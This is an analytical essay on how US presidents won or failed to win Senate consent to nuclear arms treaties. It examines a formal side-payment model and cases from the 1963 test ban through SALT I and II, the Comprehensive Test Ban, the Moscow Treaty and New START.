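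These numbers break one of the model's assumptions. In an appendix, Kreps and colleagues require every player's *g* to be more than four times the rival's military effort, so that nobody wants to arm more because the rival has disarmed. Here that means more than 0.8, and the president's *g* is only 0.2. No dove can meet this requirement unless the United States starts out ahead of its rival. If the United States starts at 0.30 and the rival at 0.10, with *g* at 0.45, 2.5 and 3.0, a treaty that cuts them by 0.18 and 0.05 satisfies all the assumptions. The endorser then asks for 0.05 if the treaty is safe, when the president gains 0.16, and 0.53 if it isn't, when the president gains 0.09. The president again pays only for the safe treaty.

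### The Moscow Treaty

Kreps and colleagues test the model on two pairs of agreements, each with a Republican and a Democratic president. In the first pair, Nixon won consent to SALT I after promising weapons that his administration largely wanted anyway. Carter offered more defense spending than he wanted in order to win consent to SALT II, but the Senate never voted on it. The second pair is the Moscow Treaty and New START.

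Bush did not want a treaty at first. When Putin visited Washington in November 2001, Bush announced that, whatever Russia did, the United States would cut its deployed long-range warheads over the next decade to the range the treaty later adopted. He saw no need for "endless hours of arms control discussions," according to *Nuclear Arms Control*, a Congressional Research Service report (Woolf 2011). Putin wanted a binding agreement with counting rules and inspections, under which both sides would destroy the warheads they removed.

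Bush's officials disagreed about the form of the agreement. The Pentagon wanted to remain free to raise or lower the number of weapons. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, favored a binding agreement because it would help Putin answer Russian critics of his cooperation with Washington. In February 2002 Powell told senators that the agreement might be a treaty or an executive agreement, which would need only a majority in each house. Biden and Helms then wrote to the White House to insist on a treaty. Two months later Bush announced that the agreement would be a treaty.

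Putin got his treaty, but its terms were the ones Bush wanted. Each side could choose its own mix of weapons, and neither had to destroy any warheads or launchers. Monitoring depended on START I, which was due to expire in 2009. The deadline for meeting the warhead limit was 31 December 2012, the same day the Moscow Treaty was due to expire, but New START replaced the treaty in February 2011. The two governments could not agree on a title, and the Americans reportedly kept out the word "arms" because it might imply that they had to destroy weapons.

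Republican senators liked the freedom this left the United States. Democrats considered the treaty weak but preferred it to nothing. The Foreign Relations Committee approved it 19 to 0 in February 2003, with two conditions and six declarations that the White House had accepted, according to the Office of Senator Richard Lugar's *Foreign Relations Committee Approves Moscow Treaty; First Action of Lugar Chairmanship*. The U.S. Senate's *Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (as passed by the Senate)* shows that the conditions required two annual reports, one on how each side was carrying out the treaty and one on how American aid could help Russia do so and keep its nuclear materials secure. Neither condition required spending on American weapons.

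On the Senate floor, John Kerry called the Moscow Treaty "as flimsy a treaty as the Senate has ever considered." Senators voted 50 to 45 against his proposed monitoring requirements and 50 to 44 against Carl Levin's proposal that the president consult the Senate before withdrawing. Kucia's *Senate Endorses Nuclear Reductions Treaty; Duma Delays* reports that Biden opposed both proposals because he had promised to vote against changes if the White House accepted the committee's terms. After the final vote, Bush's *Statement on Senate Ratification of the Moscow Treaty on Strategic Offensive Reductions* (2003) thanked Lugar and Biden for negotiating the unanimous result.

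So Bush did bargain, but he offered reports, mostly to Democrats who wanted a stronger treaty. In the model, a hawkish president needs consent from senators who fear that a treaty goes too far, and Bush faced very few of them.

### Another reason the vote was easy

Kreps and colleagues argue that New START should have passed as smoothly as the Moscow Treaty if only its terms had mattered. New START set a lower limit of 1,550 warheads, but it counted each bomber as one warhead however many it carried, so by some counts the Moscow Treaty cut deeper. Neither treaty required either side to destroy warheads. The main difference was New START's new inspection system, which gave senators more to examine. Relations with Russia had also worsened after its 2008 war with Georgia, though Kreps and colleagues think doubts about Obama made this matter more.

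In floor remarks recorded in *Moscow Treaty*, Biden gave senators a simpler explanation: "There is not much to this treaty." The administration had told the committee that it would make the cuts anyway, so if the Senate attached a condition Bush disliked, he could abandon the treaty and reduce the warheads on his own.

Biden compared this with 1988, when he had fought for the condition on treaty interpretation. Reagan badly wanted the INF Treaty and was unlikely to give it up over a condition, but Bush might well have abandoned his treaty. Biden thought a constitutional fight was "not worth the candle" on a treaty with so little in it.

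His account creates a difficulty for the model, which defines a dove as someone who would cut even if the rival did not. Bush fitted that description on warheads. Senators could not have learned from his signature that Russia would comply, because he planned to cut either way. Kreps and colleagues could reply that he was storing the removed warheads, so his cuts were easy to reverse, and that his overall military effort was not falling. That is a fair answer, but it means the two treaties were less alike than their warhead limits suggest. The comparison still supports the view that senators trusted Bush more than Obama, but it does not show how much of the difference in side payments came from trust.

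Biden's comparison also suggests that the price depends on how much the president wants the treaty. In the model, the president pays the endorser just enough to win support, but real senators can hold out for more. In the example, the endorser would settle for 0.05, while the president would pay up to 0.11. An endorser who knew this could ask for nearly 0.11, and an eager president would pay more than a reluctant one for the same treaty.

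### What polarization does to the price

As the parties move apart, a Democratic president and the pivotal senator disagree more about defense, and each party gains more from the other's defeats. Kreps and colleagues predict that more Democratic presidents will have the credibility problem of a dove and will have to make larger side payments for treaties with smaller arms cuts. Some will refuse and turn to executive agreements, which don't need a two-thirds Senate vote.

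In the example, if the endorser's gain from defeating the president rises from 0.10 to 0.15, the price of a safe treaty doubles to about 0.10. If the endorser's gain rises above 0.16, the price exceeds the president's whole gain, so he must gamble or give up. Partisan feeling does more damage in the pivotal senator, who would vote against a treaty she knew to be safe if she gained just 0.07 from the president's defeat.

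Events since New START offer little evidence on the prediction, because the Senate has not voted on another nuclear arms treaty with Russia. Obama's decision not to submit the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran as a treaty fits the prediction, but Kreps and colleagues already knew about it when they published in 2018.

*Electoral Politics, Party Polarization, and Arms Control* (2019) supports the partisan half of the argument. It uses estimates of senators' ideological positions and historical evidence to argue that polarization and elections explain most of the opposition to New START. Obama held the vote after the midterm elections, which gave a few moderate Republicans enough political cover to support the treaty. If that is right, he needed fewer concessions to win consent partly because the election was over, a reason unrelated to whether the treaty was safe.

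### Problems with the evidence

Four cases are few, and one of them, SALT II, never reached a vote, so nobody can check how close Carter came to winning consent. Other treaties can also test the model. In 1967, under Johnson, a Democrat, the Senate approved the Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit, by 88 to 0. This may not count against the model, because Johnson was fighting a war in Vietnam and hardly looked like a dove. But it shows the risk of judging a president's hawkishness by his party.

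Kreps and colleagues place the players with DW-NOMINATE, which ranks legislators from left to right by their votes on all subjects, not just defense. On this scale Sam Nunn, whose support Carter sought for SALT II, stood slightly to the left of the pivotal senator. In the model, an endorser more dovish than the pivotal senator supports a safe treaty without asking for anything in return, but Nunn asked for a larger defense budget. Either the scale is a poor measure of his views on defense, which seems likely, or endorsers want concessions for reasons that the model leaves out.

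Even a perfect measure of hawkishness might not explain why an endorser asked for a large side payment. In the example, an endorser with no partisan motive and a *g* of 3.0 would ask for the same 0.05 as the partisan one with a *g* of 1.2, so someone who saw only the payment for a safe treaty could not tell them apart. The pivotal senator also has to know how partisan an endorser is before she can judge the request, because an endorser who gained 0.29 from the president's defeat would ask for 0.24 even if the rival were honest.

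The payments can also mislead a senator who benefits from them. Kreps and colleagues assume for simplicity that she does not benefit, but acknowledge that if she did, a president might buy her vote for an unsafe treaty. The assumption matters because their cases involve defense budgets and nuclear weapons programs, which many hawkish senators want. A senator who voted for New START after Obama promised the weapons money may have believed that the treaty was safe, or may have wanted the money enough to accept the risk.

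Clinton's bargain over the Chemical Weapons Convention fits the model only in part. He had to make concessions, as the model predicts for a dove. But Kreps and colleagues expect side payments to concern defense, because a senator who supported a security treaty in exchange for something unrelated would look bad and lose credibility. Helms wanted the foreign affairs agencies reorganized, and he got that without endorsing the treaty. He could demand it because he controlled the Foreign Relations Committee, a power the model does not include.

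The model also leaves out the chemical industry. Kreps and colleagues argue that few interest groups care about arms control, and that most of those that do are ideological. That is reasonable for nuclear missiles, but American chemical companies stood to lose sales if the United States stayed outside the Convention. Their interest gave Republican senators a reason to vote yes that did not depend on side payments from Clinton. On trade agreements, by contrast, many groups lobby and inform Congress, so a president has more people to satisfy and less of an information advantage.

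In the model, the rival does little except accept or refuse the treaty. A real government might concede more if it knew that the Senate was hawkish, and the president could then get a better treaty instead of offering senators side payments. Kreps and colleagues answer that this would not end the bargaining at home, because an endorser cannot credibly promise to ask for nothing more after the signing. A rival might also refuse a treaty if it expected the president to win votes by funding new weapons, but neither the Soviet Union nor Russia seems to have objected to the spending that Carter and Obama offered.

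Foreign governments may also judge hawks and doves differently from senators. Mattes and Weeks (2022), in *Reacting to the Olive Branch*, argue that a hawk who makes a peaceful gesture may face distrust abroad that offsets his advantage at home. A hawk's treaty could then win Senate consent easily but be hard to negotiate. Their earlier finding about a hawk's advantage concerns public opinion, so it may not apply to senators. In December 2010, 83 percent of Americans told the Pew Research Center that they had heard little or nothing about New START, so senators probably faced little pressure from voters.

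The model's largest omission is the military. Kreps and colleagues count as the premium only what presidents concede beyond what it takes to win support from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. This makes Nixon's premium look smaller, because much of what he gave for SALT I went to the chiefs. Kreps and colleagues reply that he lost little by funding a submarine and a bomber he already wanted. By that measure, the premium is the president's reluctance to make a concession, so funding the same weapons can be a large concession for a dove and none for a hawk.

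They also point out that a president can often appoint chiefs who share his views. Under the model, senators should therefore learn less from the chiefs' support than from a skeptical senator's. Yet Lott cited senior commanders' advice as one reason he supported the Chemical Weapons Convention, even though Clinton was their commander in chief.

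## Endorsements from the Joint Chiefs and the weapons laboratories

Lott was following an old Senate habit. On nuclear treaties, undecided senators want to hear from the Joint Chiefs and from the directors of Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the three national laboratories that develop and maintain American nuclear weapons.

The chiefs and laboratory directors know things that most senators cannot check. For example, the size of the smallest foreign nuclear test the United States can detect is partly secret. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Witnesses* (1999) shows that the committee followed an open hearing on the test ban with a closed one, for which staff needed nuclear clearances. The chiefs and directors would also bear the consequences of a bad treaty, since the chiefs might have to fight under its limits and the directors have to vouch for the warheads.

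When the Joint Chiefs and the weapons laboratories support a treaty, they usually request "safeguards," commitments to maintain weapons work, laboratories or monitoring within the treaty's limits. Medalia (2009), in *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, a Congressional Research Service report, explains that safeguards matter to a president because senators can bargain over them. Debating a treaty's merits often changes no votes, since each side repeats its case.

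### The chiefs' price in 1963

In June 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed banning all nuclear tests. They thought a ban would endanger national security unless it allowed tests too small to detect and provided for on-site verification, according to their *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara* (1963). In July Kennedy taped a White House meeting at which he discussed their opposition, according to the John F. Kennedy Presidential Library's *John F. Kennedy Library releases 1963 Presidential Recording* (2007).

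Negotiators in Moscow began that month by seeking a complete ban, but left out underground tests because they could not agree on how to monitor them. On 12 August the chiefs accepted the result. Their *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* called the progress the Soviets might make by cheating "a relatively minor factor" if the United States maintained adequate safeguards. They worried more that the treaty would cause "euphoria" and that Americans would become less vigilant. Three days later their chairman, Maxwell Taylor, gave senators a list of four safeguards.

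Senators suspected that the chiefs were supporting a decision Kennedy had already made, so they asked each one whether he would have favored the treaty before American negotiators initialed it. According to Time magazine, Earle Wheeler of the Army said he would probably have come to the same decision, and David Shoup of the Marines said he had favored initialing the treaty. David McDonald of the Navy said the initialing had not been decisive. Of the chiefs, only Curtis LeMay of the Air Force had reservations. Thomas Power, who commanded the country's nuclear bombers and long-range missiles, opposed the treaty.

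Henry Jackson, a Washington Democrat who specialized in defense, pressed the chiefs to spell out how the government would carry out the safeguards. Everett Dirksen, the Republican leader, and Mike Mansfield, the Democratic leader, met with Kennedy and suggested that he put his commitments in writing. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views*, gave eight "unqualified and unequivocal assurances," four of which matched the chiefs' list.

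| What the chiefs asked for | What Kennedy promised | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| An aggressive program of underground tests | To carry it forward "vigorously and diligently," with the necessary funds | The United States tested underground until September 1992 |
| Modern weapons laboratories | Strong laboratories and a vigorous program of weapons development | Later safeguards repeated the promise |
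| The ability to resume atmospheric tests promptly | Readiness to resume them at once if the Soviets broke the treaty | Ford reduced this to a "basic capability" in 1976, and Congress banned spending on it in 1993 |
| Better monitoring of Soviet and Chinese nuclear activity | Better facilities for detecting violations | The Senate made monitoring and intelligence separate safeguards in 1990 |

The other four assurances answered particular senators' worries. Kennedy confirmed that the treaty did not limit the use of nuclear weapons in war. The Congressional Record's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* shows that J. William Fulbright, the Foreign Relations chairman, cited this on the floor when a colleague raised the question. Kennedy also promised to act if anyone used Cuba to get around the treaty. This gave senators who worried about Soviet troops there an alternative to Goldwater's condition, which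 got only 17 votes two weeks later.

The Congressional Research Service report credits the letter with winning Dirksen's support "and with it, that of the Senate." The vote count makes this plausible. The treaty passed 80 to 19, with 14 more votes than it needed, and about 25 of the yes votes were Republican. If Dirksen and 14 other supporters had voted no, it would have failed.

### Underground testing after the treaty

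In 1963 nobody knew how much weapons designers could learn from underground tests. Carl Walske, the Pentagon's senior atomic energy official, told Congress in 1971 that without the tests since 1963 the newest American missiles might have been only "a fraction as effective" against defended targets. The United States conducted most of its more than 1,000 nuclear tests after the Limited Test Ban Treaty took effect. The treaty largely ended fallout from American and Soviet tests, but the concession that secured Senate consent allowed weapons development to continue without slowing.

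The promise to stay ready for atmospheric testing lasted less well. In *Statement of C. Paul Robinson* (1999), the director of Sandia told senators that the budget for this readiness fell by about 50 percent a year once the treaty was in force. Staying ready was expensive, and successful underground testing had made it less important. The armed services benefited from underground tests every year but would need atmospheric readiness only if the treaty collapsed.

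The Senate returned to safeguards in 1990, when it consented to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty and wrote them into a declaration. They included a commitment to "effective and continuing" underground tests. Two years later Congress suspended testing for nine months, and the United States has not tested since.

### Clinton's six safeguards and stockpile stewardship

The Comprehensive Test Ban would make the suspension of nuclear testing permanent, so Clinton could not offer the chiefs continued underground testing, which had mattered most to them in 1963. His officials needed a substitute that the laboratories would accept.

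In August 1995 the White House asked the three laboratory directors, "What would it take to get you on-board?" According to Robinson, officials then offered one provision after another, which became the six safeguards, lettered A to F. Four updated the 1963 safeguards on laboratories, the ability to resume testing, research on monitoring, and intelligence. Safeguard A replaced underground testing with a program called stockpile stewardship.

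Under Safeguard F, which was new, the president would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty if the government could no longer certify the safety or reliability of a critical weapon without testing it. Robinson called this the most important concession "by far," and wrote that the White House agreed to it "somewhat to our dismay." The directors may have half expected a refusal, which would have let them oppose the treaty.

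Under stockpile stewardship, the laboratories look for faults in aging warheads and judge whether the weapons still work, without setting off a nuclear explosion. Each year they took in 11 warheads of each of the nine deployed types and cut open one of the 11, Biden (1999) explained in *Amendment to the CTBT on the Advice and Consent of the Senate*. Scientists also shocked plutonium with explosives in Nevada without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. They fed the results into computer models, which they checked against data from past tests. The directors then reported to the secretaries of defense and energy whether any weapon needed a nuclear test.

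Biden put the cost of the stewardship program at $45 billion over ten years. The program was a weak way to win votes because the country had already stopped testing and needed stewardship with or without the treaty. A senator who wanted the money could vote no and still expect to get it. Congress did keep funding the program, appropriating $68.9 billion between the 1996 and 2008 fiscal years, slightly more than presidents requested, and about $8.8 billion for 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2016).

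Kennedy's promise to continue underground testing had some of the same weakness, since the United States was already testing underground in 1963. But the chiefs feared that a treaty would make the country stop trying, and the promise directly addressed that fear.

### What the laboratory directors told the Senate

Clinton got the endorsement he needed from the chiefs, whose chairman, Henry Shelton, told the Armed Services Committee on 6 October 1999 that they supported ratification with the safeguards. The laboratory directors testified the next day, six days before the vote, and were much less clear.

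Tarter (1999), the Livermore director, gave the most hopeful account in *Stockpile Stewardship and a Comprehensive Test Ban*. He thought a well-supported stewardship program had an "excellent chance" of success but was "not a sure thing." He called it a race against time, because the scientists who had worked on nuclear tests would retire within about a decade and had to train their successors first.

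In *Maintaining America's Nuclear Deterrent via Stockpile Stewardship*, Los Alamos director Browne (1999) expressed confidence in a fully funded stockpile stewardship program, but said that budget shortfalls, extra work and newly discovered faults were lowering his confidence every year. He was worried in part about the weapons' plutonium cores. Scientists had first made plutonium less than sixty years earlier, and the cores would have to last longer than that. Nobody knew whether they would fail gradually or all at once.

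Robinson was the most critical. He said nobody could prove stewardship would work, and that the country's record of paying for safeguards over the long term had been "dismal." He also objected to the treaty itself because it banned even the smallest nuclear explosions, which no monitoring system could verify. He advised against a limit that the United States would obey while others secretly ran small tests.

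The next day, the Energy Department released *Joint Statement by Three Nuclear Weapons Laboratory Directors* (Robinson, Browne and Tarter, 1999), in which the directors expressed confidence in "a fully supported and sustained" program. This was consistent with their testimony, but the support depended on the senators themselves. When senators had asked whether stewardship would work, the directors had answered that it probably would if Congress paid for it for decades. Tarter complained that the program had so far received less than its request every year.

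### The amendment that Helms accepted

Clinton had sent the safeguards to the Senate with the treaty, but the resolution that reached the floor left them out. Tom Daschle and Biden therefore proposed adding all six as conditions "binding upon the President." Biden argued that conditions in the resolution could bind later presidents, unlike Clinton's promises.

He overstated how far safeguard F would bind the president. He told senators that if a laboratory director could not certify the weapons, the president "doesn't have a choice" and must withdraw. Under the text, the two secretaries would recommend whether to test, and the president would have to withdraw only if he determined that testing was necessary. Like New START's Condition 1, the safeguard depended on the president's own finding.

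Biden expected a fight, but Helms praised his explanation, said Republicans had no problem with the safeguards and asked the Senate to adopt the amendment at once. The Senate adopted it without a roll call on 12 October. The resolution that failed 48 to 51 the next day therefore already contained everything the chiefs and directors had asked for in 1995.

Helms lost nothing by agreeing, because the conditions would take effect only if the treaty passed, and they were general promises about programs most Republicans supported anyway. The Congressional Research Service report argues that nobody could measure whether a government had kept past safeguards, because they did not specify how to carry them out. It predicts that the real dispute in any future debate will be over implementation.

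### Why the safeguards won votes in 1963 but not in 1999

Party control explains part of the difference. In 1963 the president's party held about two-thirds of the Senate, and Kennedy could lose some Democrats and still win consent because most Republicans supported him. In 1999 Republicans held the majority, and Clinton won only four of their votes. But a Senate with almost the same party balance had approved the Chemical Weapons Convention two years earlier, so Republican control did not make defeat certain.

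The short schedule in 1999 hurt the treaty by limiting the conditions senators could negotiate. In 1963 senators held extensive hearings and debated for almost three weeks, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*. In 1999 each party could propose only one amendment, and the Democrats had to use theirs to restore Clinton's own safeguards. A longer negotiation could have included two more terms that Robinson had suggested, a regular review of all six safeguards and a commitment to maintain the weapons factories. Biden had wanted hearings first and final action by the end of March 2000. With more time he might have gained some votes, though Clinton was 19 votes short.

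Lott had scheduled the vote, and expected to win it, before the laboratory directors testified, although some accounts blame them for the treaty's defeat. On the day they testified, International Information Programs' *Albright's Opening Remarks Before Senate Panel* (1999), a government news report, noted that the press already thought a two-thirds vote unlikely. The directors' doubts did give opponents good material, and Kay Bailey Hutchison argued on the floor that the new diagnostic tools were "still unbuilt and unproven" (in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Floor Speech*). But those doubts were not new. Jon Kyl had the directors' written answers from an October 1997 hearing, the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *The Safety and Reliability of the U.S. Nuclear Deterrent* (1997).

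Verification was a harder problem in 1999 because the treaty covered the tests that were hardest to detect. The chiefs of June 1963 would have opposed it. The planned international monitoring network was meant to detect explosions of about one kiloton (1,000 tons of TNT). An on-site inspection would need 30 votes from the treaty organization's 51-member council. According to the Congressional Record, American intelligence agencies had decided that they needed a new estimate of their ability to monitor the ban, due around the end of the year. The Senate voted before it was ready. Safeguards could fund better sensors, but no sensor could confirm that a country had conducted no tests at all.

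Robinson preferred to let every country test up to the limit of detection. That would have answered his objection, but the other signatories would have had to agree to a different treaty.

The Republican leaders also behaved differently in 1999. Dirksen had asked Kennedy for assurances, received them and voted yes, and Lott did much the same in 1997 with Clinton's letter on the Chemical Weapons Convention. In 1999 Lott scheduled the treaty so tightly that there was almost no time to bargain, and Helms accepted the safeguards without asking for more. No one who could deliver enough votes told Clinton what concessions would win them. Some opponents sincerely believed that no safeguard could replace testing, and others wanted to defeat one of Clinton's main foreign policy goals. Either motive would explain the refusal to bargain, and the roll call does not show which one a senator had.

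The difference between the treaties probably mattered most. Kennedy gave up one way of testing and promised to use another that worked, whereas Clinton gave up all testing in exchange for a program whose own managers would not guarantee its success. This made it easy for Lott to hold his party together and hard for a wavering Republican to defend a yes vote.

### Whether a treaty needs military support

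The 1999 vote shows that military support is not sufficient. Clinton had the support of the current chiefs and a retired chairman, John Shalikashvili, and still lost badly. Six former defense secretaries and Henry Kissinger wrote letters against the treaty, which the U.S. Senate printed with its hearings. All of them had served Republican presidents, so Republican senators could cite people they trusted instead of Shelton.

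It is harder to show that military support is necessary. The chiefs did not openly oppose any of the treaties that won consent, but presidents don't usually send the Senate a treaty that the chiefs openly oppose. They bargain with the chiefs first, as Nixon did over SALT, or choose a treaty the chiefs can accept. Kennedy plainly thought he needed their support, but no president has tested that belief by going ahead without it.

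### How much an endorsement tells senators

Kreps and colleagues doubt that senators learn much from chiefs whom the president has appointed. The events of 1963 lend this some support. Taylor had been Kennedy's personal military adviser, and McDonald had become head of the Navy days before the treaty was signed, after Kennedy declined to keep McDonald's predecessor. But Kennedy had also appointed LeMay, who let senators see his reservations. That made the other chiefs' support more believable, as did the senators' question about what the chiefs would have said before the treaty was initialed.

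Senators learned less from Shelton's endorsement, because Clinton had appointed him and the chiefs' position was the same as the administration's. The laboratory directors were more independent. A subsidiary of Lockheed Martin ran Sandia, and the University of California ran the other two laboratories. Robinson said that, by tradition, nobody in the government reviewed the directors' testimony in advance.

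The laboratory directors had interests too, because stewardship funded their laboratories. Any director would warn at budget time that the program would fail without more money, so senators could reasonably discount some of that warning. They had more reason to take seriously Robinson's objection to a ban on undetectable tests, because it won Sandia no money and embarrassed the administration that funded the laboratory.

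## The Jackson amendment to SALT I and the failure of SALT II

The Joint Chiefs also set conditions for supporting SALT I. Nixon met them in 1972 by promising new weapons, and the Senate approved both parts by 88 votes to 2. Seven years later Carter won over the chiefs too, but several senators wanted more than the chiefs did, and SALT II never came to a vote. Carter also had to negotiate under a standard that Nixon had accepted to satisfy Senator Henry Jackson, who thought the 1972 limits favored the Soviet Union.

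### Why unequal numbers gave Jackson an opening

The ABM Treaty restricted missile defense, which Jackson favored but the Senate was lukewarm about. In 1969 senators had split evenly on cutting off money for the American system, and only Vice President Spiro Agnew's vote saved it, according to Woolf's *Bargaining With Nuclear Modernization* (2020).

The Interim Agreement was easier to attack. It barred both sides from starting to build new fixed launchers for land-based long-range missiles after 1 July 1972 (*1972 SALT I*, 1972). Either side could add submarine missiles, up to an agreed level, if it dismantled older launchers. Aerospace Corporation (2021) describes the agreement as a "holding action" to allow time for further talks.

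The Soviet Union had more launchers when the freeze began, so it kept more. *Jimmy Carter and SALT II* (Oyos 1996) gives the totals.

| Launchers allowed | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based long-range missiles | 1,054 | 1,608 |
| Submarine missiles | 656 | 740 |
| Total | 1,710 | 2,348 |

Nixon's officials answered that the United States led in long-range bombers, overseas bases and missiles with several warheads, none of which the agreement limited. Jackson replied, "You cannot freeze technology," according to an article in the Congressional Record (1972). The Soviets could catch up in technology while the agreement kept the Americans behind in launchers. This objection was weak against a five-year freeze but much stronger against a permanent treaty with the same numbers, so Jackson concentrated on the next treaty.

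Nixon's choice of procedure helped Jackson. The State Department had recommended sending the ABM Treaty to the Senate alone and the Interim Agreement to both houses, because the Interim Agreement was limited in scope and duration. The joint resolution approving it was ordinary legislation, which Jackson could amend by a simple majority and which would become law with Nixon's signature.

### What Nixon paid

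By January 1972 the administration had heard that no more than twenty senators would oppose an agreement. But Nixon wanted a landslide, and for that he needed the support of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Just before the administration concluded the agreements, the chiefs and Defense Secretary Melvin Laird demanded newer forces. The administration promised money for the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber, along with other increases in the defense budget.

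Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, later said that the administration had promised what it was "determined to do anyway." Kreps and colleagues support his account by noting that Nixon had asked for extra Trident money for 1973 before he signed SALT I.

Kissinger met Jackson and other senators before the Moscow summit, and Nixon told his aide Alexander Haig to "pick off individual Senators" on the right. Haig thought the president would have trouble with conservative Republicans but that "they have nowhere else to go." Carter, as a Democrat, would not have this hold over the Republican right.

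NZPA-Reuter's *Changes in Pact Text* reports that the Foreign Relations Committee unanimously approved both agreements in July after removing language that praised Nixon. On the Senate floor, Jackson first proposed threatening to abandon the Interim Agreement, depending on what the Soviets built next. After he dropped that proposal, the White House backed his call for equality in the next treaty.

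The administration also carried out what Kreps and colleagues call a "purge" of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency shortly after the votes, partly to placate hawks. This was a small concession for Nixon, who was inclined to do it anyway. But the agency whose job was to argue for limits lost people just as talks on a permanent treaty were starting.

### The amendment and its legal force

Jackson's amendment "urges and requests" the president to seek a future treaty that "would not limit the United States to levels of intercontinental strategic forces inferior" to those allowed the Soviet Union. The wording appears in Arms Control Wonk's *The Jackson Amendment* (2009), an article by the arms control analyst Michael Krepon. The Senate adopted it on 14 September 1972 by 56 votes to 35, according to Voteview's *92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 824*. (Krepon dates the vote three days earlier.)

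Senators had voted 76 to 15 to end debate, as *Cloture Motions* records, and passed the amended resolution the same day. Only two voted no, so most of the 35 who had opposed Jackson's amendment accepted it as part of the package. The House agreed to the Senate's version 308 to 4, and Nixon signed it on 30 September.

The amendment was part of a public law, but it expressed only the "sense of the Congress," so a president could ignore it without breaking the law. It also left the Interim Agreement unchanged, so the Soviet government had nothing to accept or reject.

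The Jackson amendment mattered because the next treaty would need two-thirds of the Senate, where Jackson could judge whether it met his test. Congress also attached a similar request from Alan Cranston that the president seek cuts in weapons of mass destruction, but it had much less effect. Few senators would vote against a treaty because its cuts were too small, but many might vote against one that left the United States behind the Soviet Union.

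Jackson also kept the test vague. In August he asked for the United States and the Soviet Union to have equal numbers of land-based and sea-based missiles, then for equal numbers of launchers, adjusted for throw-weight (the load a missile can carry). In September he said the balance should include bombers. A negotiator could meet the last version and fail the others, so Jackson could object to almost any outcome. Krepon thinks he intended this.

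### Equal ceilings in SALT II

In the talks that followed, the Soviets argued that they needed more weapons than the United States because they also faced British, French and Chinese nuclear forces, and American aircraft based within reach of their territory. Nixon, Ford and Carter all refused a lower American total. At Vladivostok in 1974, Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed to limit each side to 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, of which 1,320 could have multiple warheads. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* calls both figures "equal aggregate" limits.

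The amendment was probably not the only reason. Nixon and Brezhnev had already signed a declaration in May 1972 that included "the principle of equality," and Congress endorsed it in the same law (U.S. Congress, 1972). But that declaration coexisted with the unequal Interim Agreement. Jackson's amendment turned the general principle into a demand about force levels.

A high ceiling satisfied the Jackson amendment just as well as a low one, because the United States could build up to the limit. This made agreement easier in 1974 but gave supporters of disarmament a reason to dislike the result.

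Carter inherited a nearly finished treaty in January 1977 and tried to improve it. That March he publicly announced two proposals before sending them to Moscow. One would have cut the Vladivostok limits by 10 percent, and the other would have cut them much more. The Soviets rejected both. After two more years of talks, Carter signed a treaty that resembled the one he had inherited, with a protocol on cruise missiles and mobile missiles and a Soviet pledge not to use the Backfire bomber as an intercontinental weapon.

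### Jackson and Baker decline

Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979, and Carter sent it to the Senate four days later. He already looked like a dove because he had spoken in his inaugural address of eliminating nuclear weapons, cancelled the B-1, and given up the Panama Canal by treaty.

Madeleine Albright, who then handled congressional relations for the National Security Council, warned in November 1978 that Carter would have to convert 20 of 24 undecided senators. Time's *Starting the campaign for a new U.S.-Soviet arms pact* reported a similar count by Cranston, with 50 senators in favor or leaning that way, 30 against or likely to be, and 20 undecided, so Carter needed 17 of the 20. John Glenn, an Ohio Democrat, thought as many as 35 were undecided. Glenn was undecided himself because the United States had just lost the bases in Iran from which it monitored Soviet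 missile tests.

The Joint Chiefs supported the treaty by the time hearings began. An anonymous Pentagon official attributed their support to "a silent bargaining process" over defense spending.

Carter then needed a hawkish senator's support for SALT II. To please Jackson, the administration had put his protégé Edward Rowny on the negotiating team as the representative of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Rowny resigned on the eve of the signing, and Jackson compared the treaty to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich.

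Howard Baker, the Republican leader, had helped Carter win consent to the Panama Canal treaties, but he wanted to run for president in 1980. In May two White House aides predicted that he would look for a way to support SALT II while making the administration "pay a huge and well-publicized price." Instead, Baker announced his opposition on 27 June, five days after the treaty reached the Senate.

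### Nunn's defense budget bargain

That left Sam Nunn, the Georgia Democrat who would later lead the fight over the reinterpretation of the ABM Treaty. White House aides thought he might be one of the few senators who could counter Jackson, and they expected others to follow his lead. Lawton Chiles, a Florida Democrat, told a reporter why: "SALT is incredibly complicated. It hurts your head."

Nunn had questions about verification, but his main concern was that Carter had neglected the military. He offered to support the treaty in return for a larger defense budget. Carter had already promised NATO that American defense spending would rise about 3 percent a year after inflation.

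| Date in 1979 | Offer or demand |
|---|---|
| July | As hearings begin, Nunn offers support for substantial budget increases; Carter publicly resists on the 27th |
| 2 August | Nunn and two colleagues ask for real increases of "at least 4 to 5 percent" |
| Early October | Carter concedes part of the increase |
| 12 December | Carter announces a five-year program |
| 17 December | Nunn and 18 other senators raise further concerns |

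Kreps and colleagues put the December increase at "around 4 percent." In the speech, *United States Defense Policy Remarks to Members of the Business Council*, Carter (1979) said that funding authority, the amount the Pentagon could commit to spend, would grow more than 5 percent in fiscal 1981 over his request for 1980, while actual spending would grow more than 3 percent. Over five years, he said, funding would grow by an average of more than 4½ percent a year.

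The first and third figures were within or above the range Nunn wanted, and the second barely differed from Carter's old promise. This was not improper, because a new submarine takes years to pay for. But it let Carter offer Nunn a larger number while adding little to that year's budget, when inflation was high.

Carter still gave up more than Nixon had. The increase in military spending exceeded the Pentagon's own request, and Carter had campaigned on cutting the military budget by $5 billion to $7 billion. His officials also worried about appearing to buy votes. Carter later said that Nunn had used the treaty "in a legitimate fashion" to extract the promises, and that he hadn't particularly objected.

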